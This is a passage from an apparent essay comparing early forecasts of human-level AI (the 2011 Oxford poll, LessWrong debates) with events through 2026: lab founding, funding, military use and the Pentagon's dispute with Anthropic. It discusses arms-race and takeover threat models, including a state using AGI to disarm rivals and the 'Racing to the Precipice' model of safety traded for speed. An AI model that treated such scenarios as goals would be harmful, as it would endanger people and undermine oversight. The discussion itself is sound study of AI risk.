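As well as asking for dates, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 poll at Oxford asked whether people could name a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. They printed 24 answers. One respondent said the milestone had already passed, since otherwise nobody would have paid for the conference. The table gives some of the other answers.

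| Milestone | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones | Largely reached in proving theorems |
| An AI that is a human-level AI researcher | Partly reached |
| Passing the Turing test while reasoning logically and creatively | Reached in short conversations |
| Intelligence equal to a child of seven or eight | Far exceeded in schoolwork, not in physical skills |
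| Transferring abstract skills from one area to another | Largely reached |
| An AI writes the world's best chess program | Arguable, since the best programs learn to judge positions but people wrote the rest |
| Emulating the brain of a dog or monkey | Not reached |
| Agreement on the brain's core algorithms | Not reached |

The mathematician's milestone has the best claim to having been met. A strict judge could wait a little longer before counting it, because a person guided Claude's early work on the Riemann hypothesis and mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking. But the respondent was presumably thinking of results like this one. If the respondent was right about what follows the milestone, human-level AI should arrive by the end of 2031.

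An AI that could do AI research as well as people would be closer to human-level AI itself than to a warning sign of it, because it could help develop whatever was still missing. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still needed help with about half of the research tasks that would take a person an afternoon. That is too often for a human researcher in the same job, though the agents' speed and ability to work without rest might make them useful anyway.

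Ten of the 24 answers mentioned the intelligence of an animal or the emulation of a brain. The animals were mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and apes, and other people suggested a toddler. They seem to have expected AI to go through the same stages as evolution and childhood, with adult intelligence near the end. Language models skipped most of those stages. They learned to write essays and prove theorems while robots still struggled with things a rat does easily, so people who were waiting for animal-level AI as a warning didn't get one.

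The people surveyed at AGI-09 were among the most optimistic researchers in the world, but they were still too pessimistic about three milestones. They gave an even chance that AI would solve problems like a third-grade pupil by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality science by 2045. Language models could do third-grade schoolwork years before 2030. They can pass as people in short chats, though perhaps not for an hour. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is work of at least Nobel quality, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

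One expert quoted in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) anticipated that a program might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". When asked to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, participants moved their predicted dates for human-level AI by only a few years. Several thought the money would slow the field down because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Companies have since spent on that scale, mostly on computers, and it did not slow them down.

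Respondents to the 2011 poll also gave IBM's Watson a median 64.5% chance of beating the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month, and it won. Their forecast was reasonable, but one quiz a month away is little evidence of how good their judgement of 2050 was.

### Today's dates

Forecasts drifted later until shortly before language models became popular, then moved sharply earlier. In AI Impacts' list, the median researcher's date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, changed their minds even more. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and 21% by 2050.

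The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most recent dates from a large panel, collected in April and May. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. As on LessWrong, these dates are conditional. They assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Someone who shared the experts' median view on both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% and would reach 50% only around 2057.

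The Oxford poll also produced 2050, but this doesn't show that expectations stayed the same, because the panel was dating a much harder achievement. Its AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. Müller and Bostrom had asked only for a typical worker's standard in most professions and had not mentioned cost. Muehlhauser's definition allowed a machine to cost 10,000 times as much as the worker it matched.

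The panel's dates may also be too late. In April its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. People who follow AI research more closely tend to give much earlier dates, as *AI 2027* does. But such people have always given earlier dates, and they were often wrong.

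Evidence on the accuracy of past forecasts of nearer milestones is mixed. After ChatGPT's release, Scott Alexander reviewed 32 such forecasts from the 2016 AI Impacts survey in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. On the simplest summary, he found the experts' timing "just right", but he thought it was hard to decide exactly which milestones AI had reached.

That difficulty is much worse for human-level AI. Someone could argue that it has nearly arrived under Kruel's wording, which allowed for uneven ability. That would be ten years after the interviews' earliest dates, which seemed bold, and nine years before their median. It has not nearly arrived under the Oxford wording, which required common sense and social skills in virtually all cognitive work. Most of the probability in every poll also lies after 2026. The 10% dates that have passed without human-level AI don't prove the forecasts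 right or wrong, because a forecaster who gives something a 10% chance expects it not to happen.

Even if everyone agreed that human-level AI had arrived, that would be only one result by which to judge the forecasts. If it came in 2029, Kruel's interviewees would look better than the people at Oxford, who had given it a 10% chance by 2028, but the Oxford group could correctly reply that events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

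## Who was expected to build it, and who did

Respondents to the 2011 poll at Oxford estimated when the first human-level AI would be built and who would build it. They gave a probability for each type of builder listed on the form: industry, academia, "military/government", small independent groups or individuals, and open-source projects. The form also had a space for other answers.

Sandberg and Bostrom reported that respondents gave the highest figures to industry, academia and the military, with no statistically significant difference between them. Small groups and open-source projects generally got lower figures. Other answers included the finance industry, an accident in a narrow AI project (one building AI for a single kind of task), and "environmental bacterial", which Sandberg and Bostrom did not explain.

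With only 35 completed forms, the poll could easily have missed a real difference between the three favourites. The categories also overlapped. A start-up with three founders is both part of industry and a small independent group, and one participant pointed out that government AI draws on both companies and universities. People who thought an open-source project more likely to win also tended to assign a higher probability to an extremely good outcome. They may have had reasons to trust open projects, or they may just have been optimistic in general.

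### The candidates

All these candidates had supporters on the forums. The Singularity Institute planned to be the small group itself. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, led OpenCog, an open-source project. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) reports that Goertzel worried that large corporations would concentrate the world's wealth and influence government policy in their own favour. Bostrom thought open-source code could be more dangerous, because projects with the same code would be in a closer race.

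Google and IBM were the obvious corporate candidates. IBM had built the machines that beat Kasparov at chess and the champions at *Jeopardy!*. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Financial firms had fast computers, well-paid programmers and a clear use for a program that could predict better than people, and they were used to keeping their methods secret. States could outspend everyone else if they chose to.

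### Counting the projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, identified 45 AGI projects, most of them at universities or companies. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72, just over half of them at private companies.

Most of this apparent growth came from better searching. For the second survey, the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. These methods produced 26 of the 39 projects that the first survey had not listed. The researchers then recounted the projects active in 2017 and got 70.

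| Type of institution | 2017, first count | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **All projects** | **45** | **70** | **72** |

A few projects are counted in two rows. The recount shows that the number of private companies rose by about a fifth in three years. Comparing the first column with the last makes it look as if the number more than tripled. University projects did decline, mainly because the professors who led them retired or moved to other AI work.

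The totals also count a hobby project the same as a large laboratory. A project counted as active if it had shown any public activity, such as a blog post, in the previous three years. In 2020, 30 of the 72 projects had roughly five or fewer full-time staff, and another 23 had up to about fifteen. Only four had around fifty or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two Lausanne projects that aimed to simulate brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The same four had been the largest in 2017.

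The largest projects in the survey included two of today's three leading American labs. The third, Anthropic, did not exist yet. The rest of the list was a much poorer guide to today's leading developers. The researchers left out neural network groups that did not say they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to survey individually. They therefore excluded Google Brain, which they judged to work mostly on narrow AI, although its researchers had helped invent the Transformer three years earlier. They also searched carefully for an AGI project at Alibaba, which now makes some of the best Chinese models, and found none. They did find 39 other projects that professed an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it.

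### Small beginnings and large bills

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend. They raised £2 million and set up in the attic of a terraced house in London. According to Hodson, Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for the research by designing games.

Two years later, large companies began to bid for AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students had just built the image-recognition network AlexNet. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Chinese company Baidu offered the three $12 million, and that Hinton turned it down and held an auction. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out, and Microsoft left, returned and left again. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because the three wanted to work for Google.

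Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but Metz and colleagues say competition for researchers convinced him he had to sell. Hodson says DeepMind still had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. Both accounts could be true if Hassabis was thinking about what the research would cost later. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says Musk also tried to buy the company, and that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. Google paid $600 million or $650 million, depending on the account.

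By 2017 DeepMind was spending £200 million a year on staff alone. It lost £282 million that year, about 140 times the amount it had started with. Its founders still hoped to regain their independence. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), they persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards separating DeepMind from Google, and lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, but Google kept the company.

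OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit meant to be an alternative to Google. Two years later, Musk tried to take control of it and merge it with his car company, Tesla, which was developing its own supercomputers. Altman and the other founders refused, and Musk left. OpenAI urgently needed money, so Altman set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit, and in 2019 Microsoft provided $1 billion.

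Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on language models, thought this deal was making OpenAI too commercial. According to Metz et al., he and several colleagues asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 about fifteen engineers and scientists founded Anthropic. Within two years the company had accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. The founders had strong reasons to avoid depending on large technology companies, but they could not train competitive models without that money.

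The sums have since grown much larger. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI received about $11 billion more in November, in a round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had wanted at least $30 billion but lowered its target after AI shares fell.

Anthropic sold shares to the public the same month, in what The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) called the largest such sale ever. Later sales and a private placement brought the total raised to about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic needed the money because it was losing over $80 billion that year, according to Collins's *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (2026). OpenAI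 committed $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly 15,000 times what DeepMind's founders first raised.

### The hedge fund

"The finance industry", an answer given on the Oxford form, was a better guess than it must have seemed at the time. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 after making his fortune with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using machine learning. High-Flyer had already bought thousands of AI chips, and it paid for the new lab's research. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepSeek therefore did not need a technology company's support in its first years.

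The answer "finance" was still only partly right. The question was who would get there first, and DeepSeek has mostly followed close behind the American labs, releasing R1 four months after OpenAI's o1. Someone who gave that answer in 2011 may also have been imagining a trading program that gradually became intelligent, while DeepSeek is a separate company that trains language models much as its rivals do.

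Of DeepSeek's main Chinese rivals, Alibaba was already a giant, Moonshot and MiniMax were start-ups, and Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. None of these companies was on the 2020 list, whose five Chinese projects were the research labs of Baidu and Tencent, two government projects and a project on GitHub.

### Grading the small-group forecast

People who expected a small group to build AGI thought that a few unusual people would start serious work on it while large organisations were neglecting it. They also thought that such a group could finish the work without becoming large.

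The first claim did well, and it deserves some credit even though almost every company starts small. Google, Microsoft and IBM already had thousands of engineers in 2010, and someone who expected them to lead through their own research would have been surprised. Google bought DeepMind, and Microsoft relied on OpenAI for years. IBM fell so far behind that the 2020 survey mentioned it only for its work on hardware.

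The second claim has failed so far at every leading lab. DeepMind's founders fought to stay independent, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its deal with Microsoft, but both labs grew large because they needed compute and the researchers to use it. The reviewer of Mallaby's book argues that DeepMind could have raised enough money on its own, since OpenAI and Anthropic later did. But those two stayed independent by becoming enormous.

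Small groups also look more promising in hindsight than they did to anyone choosing between them at the time. Of the 72 projects in 2020, 53 had no more than about fifteen people, and none of those 53 built any of today's leading models. The forecast that some small group would matter was good, but any particular group was a bad bet. The Singularity Institute bet on itself and never built its seed AI.

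Universities trained many of the people and produced some of the most important ideas, including AlexNet, but they could not afford to keep up. Hinton's auction showed how quickly a university could lose a whole team. Volunteers did not build a leading system either. Most of the open-weight models that people download today come from companies that paid for the training themselves. The public can use these finished models for free, but does not develop them jointly as OpenCog's supporters had in mind.

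"Industry" looks like the most accurate answer in the Oxford poll as of 2026, although respondents did not clearly favor it over universities or the military. No AI fully meets the poll's definition of human-level yet, so a government could still take over the leading projects before one does. It would then be unclear who had built it, since the labs' private owners would have done most of the work.

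### How the forums helped to found the labs

The people on the forums also influenced who built AI. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute ran and the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund. His talk was the first time anyone had mentioned DeepMind in public. Hodson says Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was an "alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel.

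Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, according to Metz and colleagues. Hassabis, who had been the world's second-best chess player under 14, knew that Thiel loved the game and planned to use it to start a conversation. At a party in Thiel's house, he found a chessboard in the living room. Thiel and his firm soon invested £1.4 million, or 70% of DeepMind's first funding. Few investors were interested in AI at the time, so Hassabis might have waited a long time for another offer.

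People sometimes overstate these connections. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI risk research, is often named with Thiel as one of DeepMind's original backers. In a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn explained that his fund had not joined the first funding round and had ended up with only about 1% of the company.

The link to OpenAI is less direct. Hassabis met Musk around 2012 at a conference held by Thiel's investment fund. Musk later told him about his plan to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind. In July 2015, Musk and Page argued about the danger at a birthday party, and Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds. A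 few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they founded OpenAI before the end of the year.

Musk and Altman had both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before that dinner. The book probably strengthened Musk's fears, but it can't have started them if Hassabis had already raised the subject two years before it came out. Musk's anger at losing DeepMind to Google mattered too. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was there, so this is strong testimony, but he was writing about a harsh critic of his company and may have been teasing him.

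The labs also hired people from these communities. Christiano worked at OpenAI, and Metz and colleagues report that Amodei had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and shares many members with LessWrong. Metz and colleagues oversimplify by treating the two movements as almost the same group. Many effective altruists cared mainly about poverty or animals, and most of the engineers at these labs had never posted on either movement's forums.

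AI would probably have advanced without the forums, though perhaps under different people and more slowly at first. Hassabis was telling people in 1997 that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player, and he later took a doctorate in neuroscience to prepare for work on AI. Page already wanted Google to build AI. Hinton had been working on neural networks long before LessWrong existed, and his team's success in 2012 would have attracted investors anyway. Yudkowsky and Thiel helped one group start two years before that success, when money for AGI was hard to find.

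### Forecasters who affect the outcome

Yudkowsky expected a small, determined group to begin work on AGI, and he introduced one to its main investor. His prediction was correct, but it doesn't show that he was good at forecasting, because his introduction may have helped it come true.

Forecasters could influence some of the outcomes they predicted much more than others. Introducing people to each other could not make neural networks improve with more compute, so Moravec and Legg deserve full credit for expecting compute to matter. Forecasters could more easily influence who would build AI, and their influence over dates falls somewhere in between. Legg has spent sixteen years at DeepMind trying to build the AGI he predicted for the 2020s, and his work may have brought it closer.

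The forums may also have helped to prevent what some of their members wanted most, which was for one careful project to finish far ahead of everyone else. The Singularity Institute hoped for this outcome, but it also spread the idea that whoever built superintelligence first would decide humanity's future. That gave people who took the idea seriously a reason to start their own labs. DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the risks made them the right people to build AGI. Musk did not trust Page with AGI and helped to found OpenAI, and Amodei's group lost confidence in OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Each new lab made it less likely that any careful project would be far enough ahead to take its time.

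## What was expected of governments and armies, and what they did

In the Oxford poll, "military/government" was one of the three favourites to build the first human-level AI. Some people on the forums thought states would end up in charge even if companies did most of the early work. They argued that the side with much better AI would win any war and that governments are not naive about weapons, so no powerful government would leave the leading project in private hands. Parts of this forecast could come true separately. A state might start the winning project, keep its lead secret or seize a private company's work. Armies might use AI whoever built it, and the United States might race China.

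### The arms-race argument

Shulman had already argued with Hanson about a government that might use ems to disarm every other country. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong compared a race for AGI with the race for the atomic bomb. They worried about how quickly a country with advanced AI could invent new weapons. Drones worried them less, because a country with slightly worse drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. A government that ran its own "AI Manhattan Project" might be the only one with such technology for some months, or even for years. If it then started an intelligence explosion, rivals a few months behind would soon be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm even a country with nuclear weapons.

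The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, several years apart even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but it did not use that time to stop the Soviet programme. Shulman and Armstrong thought a country with AGI could keep its monopoly while spending much less money and with far fewer deaths. They expected governments that wanted such a monopoly, or feared a rival having one, to push the research forward and make sure they controlled it.

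They also thought an AI treaty would be worth more than any nuclear treaty but harder to enforce. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials and large specialised equipment, but AI research seemed to need only skilled people and computers. A country that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish.

The economist James Miller made a similar argument in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012). He expected an obedient superintelligence to give a country "control of everything", so he thought rivals might race at full speed even if they knew this could destroy the world. One of his imagined scenes combines the idea of a Manhattan Project with that of a small team in a basement. An American president tells the generals that the CIA has little hope of getting a spy into the Chinese project because it employs only twenty software engineers.

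The philosopher David Chalmers had put the question to soldiers. He asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military or another part of the government might try to prevent AI from being developed. They mostly thought not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong post from 2013, quoted this answer. It called the American defence and intelligence agencies a top candidate to build AGI, since they had the money, could hire some of the best people and had already run the Manhattan Project. ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI", the forums' term for AI whose goals would harm people.)

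### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first AGI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to its chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

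A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how skilled the others are, and the best team is ahead of the second by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − d. Overtaking is worth about s − d to the second team, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, so the second team does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than d/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is therefore d/e, or the maximum of 1 if d/e is greater than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

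| Leader's advantage (d) | Low enmity (e = 0.25) | Medium enmity (e = 0.5) | Complete enmity (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. If every level of skill is equally likely, the average gap is a third of the skill range with two teams and a tenth with nine. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much caution it must give up to win.

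These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure skill and caution on the same scale. Hanson disputed the model's assumption that only first place matters. If the second company to build AGI can still earn a good profit, it has much less reason to neglect safety.

### What other forum members replied

In another LessWrong discussion from 2013, the original poster thought there was a fair chance that a government would build the first AGI. The poster expected the US military to confiscate the work from a company such as Google or Goldman Sachs, unless the military was already secretly ahead. The poster had asked people privately whether to post this, worried that officials who read about an AI arms race might start one.

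Some readers doubted that officials would notice dangerous AI. One thought most governments were still getting used to the internet and probably had nobody whose job was to watch for dangerous AI. Another mentioned governments' trouble building ordinary websites, and guessed that top engineers would rather earn $150,000 at Google than $200,000 from the government.

People who took the forecast seriously answered that the internet began as a Pentagon research project and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been ahead of everyone else in cryptography. They also argued that even a government without technical talent could ban private AGI work, just as governments stop companies from freely selling advanced weapons. But a government would first have to recognise AGI as a threat, and one reader thought this was far from certain.

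Soon after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, *Snowdenizing UFAI* proposed a way to slow down a secret government AI project. AI researchers would pledge to fight unsafe projects, if necessary by telling the public, so that managers could never fully trust their staff to keep a secret. One critic expected this to backfire because the government would hire people who had not signed, leaving fewer staff who cared about safety. Another pointed out that very few of the five million Americans with high-level security clearances had ever leaked anything on ethical grounds.

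### State projects and secret leads

No government started any of today's leading AI projects. In their 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government or military project to build AGI. A handful of projects had military connections, but most of these were doing basic research. The survey relied on published information, so it could have missed a secret project. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that governments might act mainly as regulators of private AGI research.

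The readers who expected governments to notice late were right for most of a decade. Britain, for example, let an American company, Google, buy DeepMind in 2014. The guess about salaries was also right, though much too low, since Google had recently bid $44 million for Hinton and two students.

A government would now find it very hard to hide an AI project that was ahead of the labs. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and OpenAI has committed more than that to compute for 2026 alone. A secret competitor would need similar numbers of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of researchers, whose colleagues would notice their absence.

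The Pentagon's behaviour is also evidence against a secret American lead in general AI. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told Anthropic that its Claude models had "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to force the company to supply them. He would have had little reason to do that if the department had something better in a secret laboratory. This isn't evidence about other countries, and an agency could still have a small lead in a speciality such as code-breaking. But nobody has produced evidence of a secret lead in general AI, and the forecast looks much weaker than it did when people thought twenty engineers might be enough to build it.

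### From Project Maven to the classified networks

Armies were much quicker to use AI than to build it. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video, with Google as one of its contractors. After thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, the company decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The project continued without Google. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the data company Palantir is now lead contractor on the Maven Smart System, and the US has used the system in Iran, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen.

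The labs' own restrictions on military use did not last. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons the following year. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO 2025).

A lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages of documents about these deals, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a much closer relationship than a software sale. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its operations and plans. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated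 27 February 2026, allows the company's engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on a contract clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI said the clause came from an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. Even if the signed contract left the clause out, the request shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses.

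On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified systems. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported seven companies, while a July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) listed eight, including Oracle. Her office complained in the letter that the Pentagon had released almost no details of the contracts. By then, more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used its internal AI website, GenAI.mil.

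Most of them were presumably doing office work, but the military has also used language models in combat. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

The forecast of military use has clearly come true, although the people who wrote about arms races were hardly interested in it. Shulman and Armstrong expected ordinary military AI to make little difference to the balance between leading powers. The war in Iran can't test that expectation, because Iran was never close to the United States in military strength.

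The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails most clearly on funding. The US government paid for the atomic bomb, whereas private investors are paying for AI, though the Pentagon is an important customer. Its four contracts of 2025 were worth at most $800 million together, less than 2% of what OpenAI alone committed to compute for 2026.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon did not own Claude, so it had to accept Anthropic's terms or negotiate new ones. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but still would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that kill without human control. Amodei said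 that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance that AI made possible.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military was using its model and had no technical way to stop it. The Pentagon had worked under the restrictions from the start, and its security service had cleared the company for top-secret work after an 18-month check.

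On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the military. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to meet defence needs, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

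Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks that day. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says its contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Lin also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic, and were discussing work with its newer Mythos model, even though the government had portrayed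 the company as a potential saboteur. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI suppliers.

Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The concern has some basis, because a model can refuse a request because of its training even if its maker has no access to it, but the two restrictions in Anthropic's contract could not shut down a model.

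Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but the company can still work with other agencies and sell to military contractors for their civilian business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, but the company still held a record share sale in November.

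### How close this came to a seizure

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the closest the US government is publicly known to have come to what the LessWrong writers predicted, but it still fell short. He threatened to compel Anthropic to supply a product, and the company would have kept its owners, managers and research. When Anthropic refused, the government chose to stop buying from it, which officials would not have done if they had believed the company was about to win control of the world.

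The motive was different too. People on the forums expected a government to act once it understood that superintelligence would decide every future war. Hegseth objected to a supplier having what he called veto power over the military, and he might have made the same objection to a truck manufacturer. People writing in 2013 correctly expected governments and labs to fight over control, but the reason they gave has not yet been tested. Few of them gave a date, but a forecast that the government would own or run a leading lab by now would have been wrong.

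*Snowdenizing UFAI* looks better than its critics expected in one respect, because AI workers have objected to military projects. Google employees did so in their 2018 letter against Project Maven, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in the Washington case. These workers could object openly because they worked for private companies on projects the public already knew about, whereas staff in a secret government laboratory would have risked prison. But Maven continued after Google left, much as the sceptics would have predicted.

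### Rivalry with China

Miller and the LessWrong writer both named China as the likely rival, years before most politicians discussed an AI race. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has since tightened the rules at some times and loosened them at others. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip, then allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue.

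Export controls are also evidence against part of Shulman and Armstrong's argument. They thought AI research would leave inspectors with little to look for. At the time, many people on the forums believed that AGI might run on an ordinary computer. But the leading labs need enormous data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. A treaty would still be difficult, but inspectors could count the data centres and chips.

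Neither the Chinese nor the American government created its country's leading labs. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek. But the Chinese government has closer ties to its country's labs than the US government does. Funds owned by Chinese cities have invested in Zhipu, which the US government blacklisted in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military. A month later, President Xi Jinping invited Liang, DeepSeek's founder, to a meeting with business leaders. A US official told Reuters that year that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is ordinary industrial policy, which China also applies to electric cars.

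The forecast of rivalry has therefore held up, but the race differs greatly from the one in Miller's book. Miller described two secret state projects, whereas most of the leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and the American ones sell access in nearly every country. The gaps are also months long, compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. *Racing to the Precipice* concludes that a race is most dangerous when the lead is narrow and enmity is strong. That result applies here only if a lead of a few months can be decisive, and so far it has not been.

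### Calls for a government takeover

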